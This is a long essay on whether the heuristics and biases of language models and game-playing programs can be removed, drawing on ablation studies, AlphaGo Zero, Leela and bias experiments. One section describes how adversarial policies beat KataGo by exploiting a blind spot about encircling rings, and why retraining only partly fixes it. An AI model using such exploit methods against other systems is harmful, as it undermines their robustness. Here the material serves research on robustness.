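Arithmetic and Othello have exact rules, but most everyday reasoning doesn't. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 433 short problems about ordinary events to 46 language models, and to 142 people who each answered a selection. In one problem, the soup is on the table and Ali turns on the stove. The soup should get colder, but both people and models often answer "warmer". Irrelevant details made a large difference. When the soup was replaced with coffee, 79 per cent of people answered correctly, but when it was replaced with stew, fewer than 1 per cent did.

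People were right 71 per cent of the time. A second group later retried the problems they had missed and tended to repeat their mistakes, so inattention can't explain all of them. Many of the same problems were also difficult for the models. The closest match was gemma-4-12b, a fairly small Google model, whose results had a correlation of 0.89 with people's across 22 types of question.

To find out why, Studdiford and Lupyan made six altered versions of each problem. Three changed a detail that shouldn't matter, such as replacing a painting to the north of Ali with a mountain. The other three changed something that reversed the answer, such as replacing north with south. They swapped activity between versions to identify attention heads that responded more to the irrelevant content and others that responded more to the abstract structure. They then switched off increasing numbers of each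 kind.

Switching off the content-sensitive heads made the models' answers much less like people's. Switching off the abstract heads affected this similarity less than switching off random heads did.

The results for accuracy are less clear. Studdiford and Lupyan measured how strongly each model preferred the right answer to the wrong one. Across 15 models, removing the content-sensitive heads reduced this preference more than removing abstract or random ones. But the differences were only 2 to 2.5 times their standard errors, compared with more than 11 times for likeness to people. In gemma-4-12b, the model most like people, removing the content-sensitive heads harmed accuracy less than removing random ones.

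The study provides strong evidence that the content-sensitive heads make models human-like, but only weak evidence that they make them competent. The position of these heads could also explain the loss of accuracy, because they tend to be in earlier layers, where damage can disrupt everything that comes later. The abstract heads don't look like a general core either, because across the 15 models, losing them reduced accuracy about as much as losing random heads did.

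The most accurate models, DeepSeek-R1 (90 per cent correct) and GPT-5.2 (87 per cent), resembled people less because they avoided mistakes people often made. Studdiford and Lupyan could not inspect these models' internal mechanisms. They suggest the models still match patterns but have learned to form abstractions that suit the task better. The results fit that explanation, but they would also fit a model that had learned to reason from abstract structure.

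### A mixture of mechanisms

Beckmann and Queloz take a middle position, which they call the "motley mix". In their view, a language model has many mechanisms for the same task, ranging from memorised text and crude shortcuts to exact general procedures. These work in parallel and together determine the answer. Some strengthen or suppress others, but there seems to be little central control.

In a 2025 study, Merullo and colleagues separated weights that matter for many different inputs from weights that matter for only a few. When they removed the second kind, models became worse at reciting text and at answering factual questions from memory, but mostly kept their ability to reason logically and to answer questions about a passage they were given. This gives some support to the idea of a general core, since the general abilities survived without the specialised weights. But knowing facts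 is also an ability, so the removal did make the models less capable.

A general method and a heuristic can compete inside one model, as they do when models solve logic puzzles. Researchers have found a circuit that checks whether an argument has a valid form, and others that respond to whether its statements are plausible. The plausibility circuits can outweigh the validity circuit, so a model is less likely to accept a valid argument with absurd premises, such as "all vegetations are institutions". This is close to the belief bias that Stanovich and West measured in students. The plausibility heuristic is a flaw on top of a working method when the task is to judge validity, but it might be quite useful for judging whether to believe a stranger's claim.

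Beckmann and Queloz think people, unlike language models, can override their heuristics and look for simpler, more unified explanations. They found only scattered signs of this ability inside models. This counts against the idea that current models contain the heuristics generator Ruthenis describes, at least in the computation before each token.

A model that writes out its steps can also subtract 68 from 226 one column at a time: 16 − 8 = 8, then 11 − 6 = 5, which leaves 1 in the hundreds column. The model may still find each digit using fitted rules in its neurons, but the written procedure is exact and works for numbers of any length. The answer is right only if every step is, so a model that gets each column right 99 per cent of the time will get a 20-digit subtraction completely right only about 82 per cent of the time, unless it checks its work.

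A model with a calculator would not need most of its arithmetic neurons. It would only have to recognise that the problem calls for subtraction and copy out the two numbers, so switching off 25 arithmetic neurons per layer would presumably do little harm. Whether these neurons are load-bearing can therefore depend on whether the model must answer immediately or can use a calculator.

Results from DeepSeek-R1 hint at what happens in less formal reasoning. The model writes out its reasoning before answering, and it was much more accurate than people on Studdiford and Lupyan's problems. But it wrote more on the problems people were more likely to get wrong, even after the researchers controlled for the type of question. It may have initially favored the same answers as people and used the extra steps to correct them, or those problems may take longer to work out.

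## Search and learned judgment in game-playing programs

Game-playing programs usually keep search separate from learned judgment. Programmers write a search procedure that tries out sequences of moves, and training produces a network that suggests moves and estimates who is winning without looking ahead. Researchers can measure what each contributes by running the network without the search, or giving the same search a better network, and counting how many games the program wins. This is harder to measure in a language model, where the same network produces both the first response and any later correction.

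### How a network narrows the search

A chess position has roughly 30 legal moves on average (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024, *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*). If we count each player's turn as one move, a program that looks d moves ahead has about 30^d sequences to examine. That is 810,000 for four moves, 656 billion for eight, and about 10¹¹⁸ for an entire 80-move game.

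A network can reduce both numbers in that formula. If its suggestions narrow the choice to three moves in each position, looking eight moves ahead takes only 3⁸ = 6,561 sequences. A program that tried every move could not look even three moves ahead with that many sequences. The search can also stop after eight moves, because the network estimates who is winning from there. But the narrowing can exclude the best move. If the best move is among the three suggestions 95 per cent of the time, the search includes the whole of the best eight-move line only about 66 per cent of the time.

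AlphaGo Zero, which Google DeepMind built in 2017 to play the board game Go, reduces this risk by giving unpromising moves less attention instead of none. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, explain that the program repeatedly follows a path into the future, and at each step takes the move with the highest value of

Q + U, where U is proportional to P ÷ (1 + N)

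Q is the average evaluation of the positions the program has reached through that move, P is the probability the network gave the move before the program searched it, and N is how often the program has tried it. If P is 0.4 for one move and 0.02 for another, and their evaluations stay equal, the program tries the first about 19 times before it tries the second, because 0.4 ÷ (1 + 19) = 0.02. If the first move keeps leading to bad positions, its Q falls and the program tries the second move sooner.

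Go has up to 361 possible first moves. In training, AlphaGo Zero followed 1,600 paths before each move, so an even split among 361 moves would have given each one fewer than five tries.

### AlphaGo Zero without its search

Silver's team rated several programs on the Elo scale, on which a 200-point lead means winning 75 per cent of games. With five seconds per move, AlphaGo Zero scored 5,185. Its network without search, always playing its top-rated move, scored 3,055. Search is clearly load-bearing at AlphaGo Zero's level of play. Every 200 points triples the odds of winning, so the full program should win more than 100,000 games for each one it loses to its own network.

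Still, the network's rating of 3,055 without looking ahead is close to that of the first AlphaGo, which beat the European champion in 2015 and scored 3,144 with a search running on 176 graphics processors. At these ratings, the network alone should win over a third of its games against that program.

The opposite test, removing the learned judgment and keeping the search, is harder to run because the search needs some source of suggestions and evaluations. A close approximation is AlphaGo Zero at the start of training, when it used the same search procedure with an untrained network and played at random.

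The program improved because its search and its network each made the other better. Search usually finds a better move than the network's first suggestion, so training adjusts the network to match the moves chosen by search and to predict the winner. The improved network then makes the next search stronger. This is an example of the third possibility, a general process that makes heuristics and checks them. Switching off the search after training is therefore a fairly mild test, since the network keeps what it learned from 29 million games of searching.

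### Chess without explicit search

Ruoss and colleagues tried to put the results of search into a network. They took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16, a leading search-based chess program, spend a twentieth of a second assessing each legal move. This produced 15.3 billion assessments, which would take a single copy of Stockfish about 8,864 days. They then trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict the assessments. The network scores each legal move and plays the one with the highest score.

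The network reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It can't have done this from memory, because nearly every game soon reaches a position nobody has played before. Against other programs on the site, its rating was only 2,299. Part of the reason may be that programs, unlike people, don't resign hopeless games. A chess master who examined the network's play also found occasional tactical mistakes.

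In a separate tournament between programs, the network scored 2,299 and Stockfish, given a second and a half per position, scored 2,935. The tournament also included Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program similar in design to AlphaGo Zero. Leela's network scored 2,292 when it simply played its top suggestion, 2,418 when it evaluated the position after each legal move, and 2,858 with a search of 400 steps. So search still added several hundred points to a strong network's score.

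The searchless network's oddest weakness was that it sometimes failed to finish games it had won. If one move forces checkmate in three and another in five, both get the top score, so the network may start one plan, switch to the other on its next turn, and eventually allow a draw. Ruoss and colleagues dealt with this by adding back a little explicit search, letting Stockfish choose the move whenever the network rated all five of its best moves more than 99 per cent likely to win.

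Learned judgment is better suited than search to some other positions, such as fortresses, which are defensive arrangements that the stronger side can't break through. Search has difficulty recognising a fortress because the attacker always has another harmless move to try, and the lack of progress takes a long time to become obvious. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by Daniel Monroe and the Leela team, includes a position in which their network found the only move that reached a fortress and correctly judged the game drawn.

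### Paying once or paying every time

More computation during training can replace computation during play. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 networks on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. On the largest board, ten times as much training allowed equally strong play with about one-fifteenth of the search per move, down to a minimum of a single position.

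Jones had expected a program to need much less computation during play to make up for a given reduction in training. His explanation is that a search has to improve only the current decision, while training has to improve every decision the program might face. More training therefore saves computation when a program makes many similar decisions. Suppose that training takes a million units of computation and each move takes 15, and that ten times the training would reduce each move to 1 unit. The extra training would save computation overall only after about 643,000 moves.

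Strength rose smoothly with computation in these experiments, without the jumps that a sudden insight might produce. A program with twice its opponent's computation won about two thirds of the games. It would win at the same rate if each player drew one random number per unit of computation and the highest number won. Jones wondered whether a Hex program has a pool of strategies that grows with its computation, which would fit the heuristics picture, but he allowed that the matching win rates may be a coincidence. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) mentions similar growth in strength with training computation in Connect Four and Pentago.

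Beren Millidge gave this division a name in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, which he wrote at Conjecture. A direct optimiser works out the best response to each situation when it arises:

for each new situation s, find the action a that maximises V(s, a)

Here V measures how good the action is. An amortised optimiser does most of its computation in advance. Training finds one set of parameters φ for which f(s, φ) comes close to the right answer across a large collection of solved examples, and afterwards the system only evaluates f. *Tutorial on Amortized Optimization* describes such methods as many orders of magnitude faster when similar problems keep coming up. AlphaGo Zero uses both tree search, which is direct optimisation like A* on the open grid, and learned judgment, which is amortised.

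A direct optimiser with the rules of chess and unlimited time would eventually play perfectly. Extra computation only brings an amortised optimiser closer to the best possible model of its examples, so the network that learned from Stockfish would at best play very much like Stockfish does with a twentieth of a second per move.

Millidge expects advanced AI to combine direct and amortised optimisation but to be mostly amortised, though he is quite uncertain about this. Direct optimisation takes a lot of computation when there are many possible actions, chance events or hidden information, all of which are more common in ordinary life than in board games. He notes that people also seem to use both, acting from habit in familiar situations and planning when a problem is new and they have the energy.

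On this account, many heuristics are stored results of earlier search. Whether a heuristic can be removed depends on how much computation it would take to repeat that search each time. Jones's trade-off between training and search compute suggests that the amount is large but finite, at least for Hex.

### Search inside the judgment

A network that plays without explicit search might still be searching internally. Millidge considered this possible, but thought a powerful internal search would be hard to build in a network with a fixed number of layers and no way to loop.

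In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested whether Leela's 15-layer network looks ahead with the external search switched off. They chose about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker network didn't. In one, White sacrifices a knight on the square g6, a pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, its internal activity for h4 should affect whether it chooses the knight move.

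To test this, the team replaced the network's activity with activity from a slightly altered position, one square at a time, much as Nikankin and colleagues did with sums. Doing so for the square of the player's second move reduced the odds of the correct first move by the equivalent of a fall in probability from 50 to 13 per cent. For the most influential of the unrelated squares, the equivalent fall was from 50 to 37 per cent. The team also found an attention head that carries information from the later move's square back to the earlier one. Setting one of the network's about 1.5 million attention values to zero seriously reduced the odds of the right move in over a tenth of the puzzles.

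Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that were likely to need look-ahead, and they don't claim that the network uses it everywhere. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs that the network looks up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play, though this varied greatly with the position. This is far less look-ahead than a program does when it examines thousands of positions, but it is more than just reacting to how the board looks.

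Networks that play Sokoban plan much further ahead. In this puzzle, a player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can't pull them back, so one bad push can ruin a level. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) examined a network that carries its computation over from one step to the next. The researchers could predict its actions about 50 steps in advance from its internal plan. At the start of a level, the network sometimes walked in circles, which gave it more time to compute, and they showed that training encouraged this.

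According to a follow-up, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), the network plans by recording the direction it will push a box from each square. It extends these routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the goals, and suppresses them at obstacles. Programmers use similar two-ended methods, but the network learned this one through training that only rewarded it for playing well.

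These results support Wentworth's expectation that training can produce search. However, Sokoban is more like the mazes Vendrov made an exception for than like most of what a language model does.

In Leela, look-ahead and heuristics sometimes favour different moves. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examined which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In thousands of puzzles, a middle layer had the right answer but the final output didn't. Look-ahead was working normally in these puzzles, but 87 per cent of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. Its later layers increasingly favoured safe play.

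The researchers then adjusted the network's activity so that it gave less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. This recovered 72 per cent of the lost solutions. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 more than before but failed 129 that it had solved earlier.

The preference for safety was too strong for puzzles, where sacrifices win unusually often, but it could still help in ordinary games. Most of the damage happened in the final layer, yet the network's rating was 2,268 with that layer and only 1,670 without it. The layer does more than favour safety, so the 598-point difference isn't all due to the preference, but it does show that deleting a component because it causes visible mistakes would be risky. A longer search also recovered the lost solutions without removing the preference.

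### What the bitter lesson removed

The history of these programs is the strongest evidence that heuristics are removable. Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that AI researchers have repeatedly built their own knowledge into programs, seen an early improvement, and then lost to general methods that used more computation. The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which disappointed researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. About 20 years later, programs that used learning as well as search succeeded at Go. Sutton finds the same pattern in speech recognition and computer vision.

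AlphaGo Zero comes close to a proper test of removing human knowledge, because its designers took that knowledge out and let the program build its own. After three days of training, it beat the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0, running on 4 of Google's specialised chips while the older version used 48. A larger version then beat AlphaGo Master, which had much the same design but also used human games and hand-made features, by 89 games to 11. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) extended the method to chess and shogi, where the best programs had depended on extensive specialised tuning.

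Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to imitate expert players. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught program did, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours. Some of what the experts knew apparently limited how well the imitating network played.

The self-taught program still used heuristics. It discovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later favored its own new variations. It learned surprisingly late to handle ladders, long chases across the board that human beginners learn early. Almost every move in a ladder is forced, so a program that reasoned step by step should find them easy. The delay is more consistent with a program that gradually accumulates patterns.

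Stockfish made a similar change but kept its conventional search. Its programmers wrote its evaluation rules by hand for years, and it now also uses a small neural network, as *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes. The network in Stockfish 16 learned from the evaluations of an earlier version that used human chess heuristics, so some of the old rules still influence it through its training data.

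Sutton calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and wants designers to build in only the methods that can find good approximations to that complexity. His argument therefore supports general learning methods, but it also suggests that what they learn will be intricate and full of approximations. Particular human rules could be removed from chess and Go programs, but the leading programs have all kept some form of judgment to guide the search.

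### A blind spot in Go

Learned heuristics also make mistakes, including some that people may not make. In Go, a player captures a group of connected stones by occupying every empty point next to it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. Their program lets KataGo surround a small group with a ring of stones and then surrounds the ring. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, many moves after KataGo can no longer save the ring, it still predicts a win with high confidence.

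The attacking program won 97 per cent of its games against the 2022 version of KataGo, although human amateurs can beat the attacker. One of the researchers learned its strategy and defeated several leading programs without a computer's help.

KataGo is extremely strong in normal play. In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it 2–1 with a two-stone head start, and 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports that most experts had expected him to lose. A month later, the champion Ke Jie said that people who deliberately play like fools can now beat top programs even after giving them a nine-stone head start, according to 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026).

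KataGo's developer suspected that the network's design led it to judge whether a group was safe by a local method that failed on large rings. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this by training a Go program with a transformer, which lets distant parts of the board exchange information directly. A new version of the attack beat it in 78 per cent of games. The researchers now suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that only plays copies of itself may seldom meet a position that exposes the error.

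Tseng and colleagues also tested two kinds of extra training. In the first, KataGo's developer had begun starting a small share of its practice games from positions with rings. The retrained program never lost to the original attack, but the attacker won 92 per cent of games after further training that used only 8 per cent as much computation as the defence had. Another version of the attacker won 56 per cent of games against a later KataGo that searched 65,536 positions per move. In the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to improve. The final attacker won 42 per cent of games against the final defender at the same search setting. Nearly all the successful attacks still used rings, varying their size and the stones inside in ways that hardly matter to a person.

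More search corrected Leela's overcautious moves but often didn't save KataGo, probably because of where each error lies. A check can remove a heuristic's errors only if it doesn't make the same errors itself. In the chess puzzles, Leela's first suggestion was wrong, but its evaluation favoured the position after the right move 97 per cent of the time, so a search could overrule the suggestion. KataGo's evaluation is itself wrong about rings, and the search relies on that evaluation at the end of every path. The search can't correct the error until some path reaches the capture, which may be many moves away.

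Training on known failures has a similar limit. KataGo changed its response to the rings it had practised on but did not learn a general rule for them, whereas a novice can learn to defend against rings from a short explanation. The extra training did make attacks harder. One new attack won 81 per cent of games against the nine-round defender at a low search setting, but only 4 per cent when the defender searched eight times as many positions. Learning to resist any fixed attack also took little computation, while finding new attacks took 18 times as much. Tseng's team therefore suggests looking for ways to generate a wide variety of attacks with less computation, or letting a program keep learning while its opponents do.

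## Whether language models lose their biases as they improve

KataGo learned Go mostly by playing against itself, whereas a language model learns first from human writing, including its mistakes. Some of its biases may be habits copied from that text. People often write that tails is "due" after a run of heads, so a model that predicts text well will learn to write this too. Other biases may be side effects of rules that make the model more accurate overall, such as trusting the first search result, which is usually good.

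Biases copied from people should be removable, because they help a model imitate people but don't help it once training rewards correct answers. A bias that is a side effect of a useful rule should last as long as the model needs the rule, unless the model acquires some way of checking the rule's answers. Copied biases should also run in the same direction as people's errors, while side effects needn't resemble human biases and should be worst when a model has little time or information. The two kinds can overlap, because people may have had good reasons for a habit that a model copies from them.

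Early studies gave mixed results. In 2023 Thilo Hagendorff and colleagues reported that human-like intuitive errors had emerged in language models and then disappeared in ChatGPT. A year later, Itay Itzhak and colleagues found that instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, could add biases the original model lacked. Itzhak's team then swapped the instruction data between models. Models with the same pretraining still had more similar biases than models that shared only the instruction data, so most of the pattern came from pretraining. But a model also learns most of its useful rules in pretraining, so we can't tell from this result which biases were copied habits and which were side effects of those rules.

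### Does longer thinking reduce bias?

People often compare the written reasoning of newer models to the slow deliberation that corrects a first impression. If the comparison is right, longer reasoning should reduce bias. Kraishan (2026) tested this in *The Long Road to the Same Answer* with 30 short decision scenarios, five for each of six biases: anchoring, framing, loss aversion, confirmation bias, escalation of commitment (persisting with a failing project) and availability (judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind).

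Each scenario had two versions, which differed only in something that shouldn't affect the decision, such as an irrelevant number. The models answered by choosing from a numbered scale, and the bias score was

s = k × (average answer with the manipulation − average answer without it) ÷ (n − 1)

where n is the number of options and k is +1 or −1, set so that a positive score means the answer moved the way a person's would. If an anchor moves the average answer from 4 to 5.6 on an 11-option scale, the score is 0.16.

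Kraishan tested seven models from the Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen families, and compared each reasoning model either with a related model that answered directly or with the same model when its thinking was switched off. The reasoning models ran with thinking limits of 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens. Kraishan repeated every question ten times, for a total of 12,350 calls.

The reasoning models were no less biased. Their bias scores, ignoring direction, were 0.031 larger on average, but the margin of error included zero. Bias also did not reliably decline in any model as it reasoned for longer.

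However, the seven models, all from 2025, often did very little thinking. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens, roughly a paragraph, whatever the limit. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged between 437 and 620. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 exceeded the limits and averaged between about 1,300 and 1,600. The results therefore show that a paragraph or a page of reasoning doesn't remove these biases, but not what happens when a model reasons for far longer.

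More surprisingly, only anchoring went in the same direction as in humans, with an average score of 0.163. Framing was reversed, at −0.336. Loss aversion, escalation of commitment and confirmation bias were also reversed in all seven models, although five scenarios per bias were too few to establish this firmly. Availability had almost no effect.

A model that had only copied human habits would not show them in reverse. Kraishan suggests that training on human preferences may have pushed the models past neutral. On the loss aversion questions, someone who cared only about average winnings would also get a negative score, so a negative score might just be sensible. This complicates the main result, because Kraishan's measure of the size of a bias counts movement in either direction. A model could look more biased if thinking made it better at calculating average winnings.

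Each call also contained only one version of a scenario. Like the students who saw only one wording of a framing question, the models had no cue to check for a mistake, so longer thinking may not have helped them find it.

Kraishan then added an instruction to restate every number in the question before answering. Anchoring fell in all five anchoring scenarios, but by only 0.015 on average, about a tenth of the anchoring effect. This narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .057). That threshold is hard to reach with only five scenarios, because all five would change in the same direction by chance one time in 16.

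Bias scores also depend on what comes before the question. Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026), in *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, gave eight older models the same kind of scenario, sometimes after an opening message from a user. Even a neutral message raised measured bias in seven of the eight models, including Llama-3.1-8B, where it rose from 0.350 to 0.436. Six models were more biased after a message that expressed a human bias than after no message, but five showed less bias after that message than after the neutral one.

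The models also didn't become especially prone to the particular bias a user showed, such as anchoring on a number. So the models weren't just imitating the user's reasoning, and a score from an isolated question is a poor guide to how a model will behave in a conversation.

### Taking a bias out

To find out whether a bias is load-bearing, researchers have to reduce it and see what else gets worse. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, did this with two models from 2024, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. They wrote pairs of prompts that were nearly identical, except that one encouraged the model to trust a heuristic and the other encouraged it to doubt the heuristic. The average difference in the model's internal activity between the two gave them a direction v, which they subtracted while the model was answering:

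h′ = h − α × v

Here h is the activity in one layer and α sets the strength of the intervention. The team found a separate direction for each of four groups of biases. One group covered errors of judgment, such as anchoring and the sunk-cost effect. Another covered answers that change with the form of the information, as when a model prefers whichever product comes first in a comparison. The other two were social stereotypes and response habits, such as picking the first option in a survey.

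The interventions reduced the bias score by 26 to 32 per cent. The team then gave the altered models 25 tests of general ability. Llama lost less than one percentage point on average. Qwen lost 0.3 points when the team reduced stereotypes and 1.1 when it reduced response habits, but 10.8 when it reduced the effects of form and 19.0 when it reduced errors of judgment.

Qwen may have lost ability simply because the intervention was rough, rather than because its errors of judgment come from something load-bearing. The two interventions that reduced ability were much stronger than the harmless ones. They used an α of 3.0 at the model's first layer, where a disturbance affects everything that follows, while the harmless ones used 0.3 or 0.4 at later layers. Huang and colleagues also found that subtracting random directions reduced bias almost as much as subtracting the directions they had learned,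 so they evidently hadn't isolated a particular heuristic.

Llama's result is easier to interpret. A model can apparently stop giving more than a quarter of its biased answers and still perform almost as well, so at least those errors were removable. Most of its biased answers remained, and some may come from rules that Llama needs. Switching off content-sensitive attention heads left similar uncertainty about accuracy.

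Written warnings worked well on some biases. CogBias attributes models' usual tendency to choose the first option largely to how developers train them to respond, and a warning made their choices much less dependent on the order of the options. But warnings about errors of judgment made those errors slightly worse.

Another way to reduce bias is to ask for several estimates and average them, which sometimes improves people's accuracy. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) asked models for five weighted estimates instead of one. The anchors were the true figure multiplied by 1.5 and divided by 1.5, or 900 and 400 km for a 600 km river. Jhang's index is 0 for a model that ignores the anchors and 1 for a model whose estimates move in full proportion to them.

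A technique that reduces a bias in one model can make the same bias worse in another, or lower accuracy on something else. Using five estimates instead of one reduced the anchoring score of Qwen3-8B, a small model, from 0.946 to 0.338, but raised its average error on a set of probability problems by about 0.6 percentage points. In gpt-oss-120b, a larger model, anchoring rose from 0.039 to 0.197, and the model became 10.7 points worse at a very easy task, saying how likely an event was after the prompt had stated that it happened. Claude Sonnet 5.5 became 4.2 points better at that task but about one point worse on the probability problems.

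### The newest models, with and without the evidence

Jhang's tests included some of the newest models that researchers have tested for cognitive bias, among them GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Several classic errors have nearly gone. In one type of problem, 1 per cent of cases have some condition, and a test detects 90 per cent of these but also gives a false alarm in 10 per cent of the others. After a positive result, the chance of the condition is

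(0.01 × 0.9) ÷ (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1) = 8.3 per cent

People often ignore the 1 per cent and give a much higher figure. The models, including Qwen3-8B, were almost exactly right. This task is easier than judging from a personality sketch whether someone is an engineer or a lawyer, because the problem supplies every number and a model only has to identify it as one for Bayes' rule.

Supposedly random numbers had little effect on the answers of GPT-6.1 Sol or Sonnet 5.5. But Jhang's questions had factual answers that strong models often know, and people also anchor less when they know more about a quantity. The newer models might still anchor when they don't know the answer. Earlier studies conflict on whether more capable models anchor less. Two that Jhang cites found less anchoring in reasoning models, while another found that it persisted in stronger GPT models even when they were told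 to ignore the number.

Jhang also cites a comparison of people and GPT-5 on the conjunction fallacy, the error of rating a combination of events as more likely than one of its parts. For example, someone might think a keen birdwatcher is more likely to be a lorry driver who belongs to a birdwatching club than to be a lorry driver. People made this error in 58.5 per cent of judgments and GPT-5 in 18.8 per cent.

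Strong biases reappear when models have to find the evidence themselves. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, built 1,000 small collections of documents, some of them misleading, about invented people and events. They had ten models answer questions by searching the collections and opening documents. In one experiment, they swapped the order of two search results, one supporting the right answer and the other a wrong one. The model could take only three actions before answering.

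Claude Opus 5 gave the wrong answer 26 percentage points more often when the misleading document came first, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so 45.5 points more often. When the ten models received all the relevant documents in full at the start, their order had no detectable effect on nine of the models.

The tight limit probably explains much of this. In one of Xiao and Yu's examples, three documents support the right answer and two support the wrong one, so a model that reads all five can follow the majority. A model limited to one search and two documents might see one on each side, leaving it little basis for choosing except the ranking. Real search engines usually put better sources first, so trusting the ranking is a reasonable rule, though it fails here. A more cautious model could refuse to choose, as GLM-5 did in 89 per cent of these trials, but Opus 5 refused in only 3 per cent.

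The same error also had different causes in different models. In the 58 trials where the misleading document came first but Opus 5 opened the right one, it never gave the wrong answer. GPT-5.6 Sol opened the right document in 193 such trials and still gave the wrong answer in 69 per cent of them. Better searching would help Opus 5 a great deal, but Sol would also have to weigh what it has read better.

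Xiao and Yu also tested for the sunk-cost effect by starting each model with a record of ten steps along a dead end. Compared with an equally long record of neutral steps, this reduced the likelihood of switching to a productive line of search by 15 percentage points for Opus 5, 5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 63.5 for Qwen3-Next. Whether the prompt described the earlier work as the model's own or somebody else's made no detectable difference. A classic explanation of the effect in people is that they feel responsible for the course they chose, but that can't explain the models' behavior if ownership makes no difference. It seems more likely that these models have learned to continue whatever work is already in front of them, which is useful for an agent in the middle of a long task.

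In a third experiment, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked the model to check it. GPT-5.6 Sol became 42 points less accurate, mostly because its searches found less of the evidence against the suggestion. GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster model in the same family, had the same problem. It tended to repeat the suggested name in its queries, so the keyword search returned documents about that name.

Here the bias was mostly removable. Xiao and Yu told the models to search for evidence against their leading answer, with the same limit of eight actions. Sol and Luna recovered accuracy, and GLM-5 gained 30 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which hadn't shown the bias, was essentially unchanged. Opus 5 had shown no detectable loss either, so a capable model doesn't need this bias. The exception was MiniMax M2.5, which opened more of the contrary evidence but became 10.5 points less accurate. Its main problem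 seems to be how it uses evidence, and the extra reading may have given it more to misjudge.

### Easy questions, every time

A model can perform worse than its best work suggests for reasons other than cognitive bias. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people would find easy. In one, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them, and in another it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in groups of four close variants, so the exam can measure whether a model answers correctly every time as well as whether it can do so at all.

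The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try. Given four tries, they succeeded in every family of questions. But their average fell to 86 per cent when they had to answer correctly across repeated tries and close variants. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was the leader, according to *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026).

Some drop is inevitable, because a model that is right 97 per cent of the time, with its errors scattered at random, will get four answers in a row right only about 89 per cent of the time. The exam also doesn't measure how often models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues chose starting questions that at least one of five slightly older models had already got wrong, and favoured failures that would look absurd.

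About 73 per cent of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text. Some visual tasks appear to be beyond current models. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), three people averaged 96.1 per cent on tasks such as counting the separate regions in a picture, while GPT-5.5 solved 9 of 85 and Claude Fable 5 solved 3. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which tested models on 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also found consistent weaknesses in the models.

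In text, models have mostly closed the gap with people. SimpleBench, a set of trick questions about everyday situations, used to advertise that people did better than every model, but that claim is now crossed out on its website. The human score of 83.7 per cent came from only nine people.

As models improve, they seem to use the abilities they already have more reliably. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol each try three times to trace each fault to its cause. The share of cases that Sol solved at least once was only 2 to 7 percentage points higher than Luna's, but the share solved on some attempts and missed on others fell from 32–36 per cent with Luna to 7–8 per cent with Sol. Such lapses become less common as models improve, whereas the failures in *An Exam for Active Observers* will presumably last until models learn to see differently.

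Such lapses survive even in models that can do research mathematics. Kelly and colleagues cite AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem and a reported formalisation in Lean of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Lean is a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. Models can have both these successes and these lapses partly because people judge a proof by the best attempt and reliability by the worst. If a model has a 5 per cent chance of finding a proof each time it tries, 100 independent attempts will find one more than 99 per cent of the time. A proof checker can reject the failed attempts, but nothing checks the model's count of the coffee mugs.

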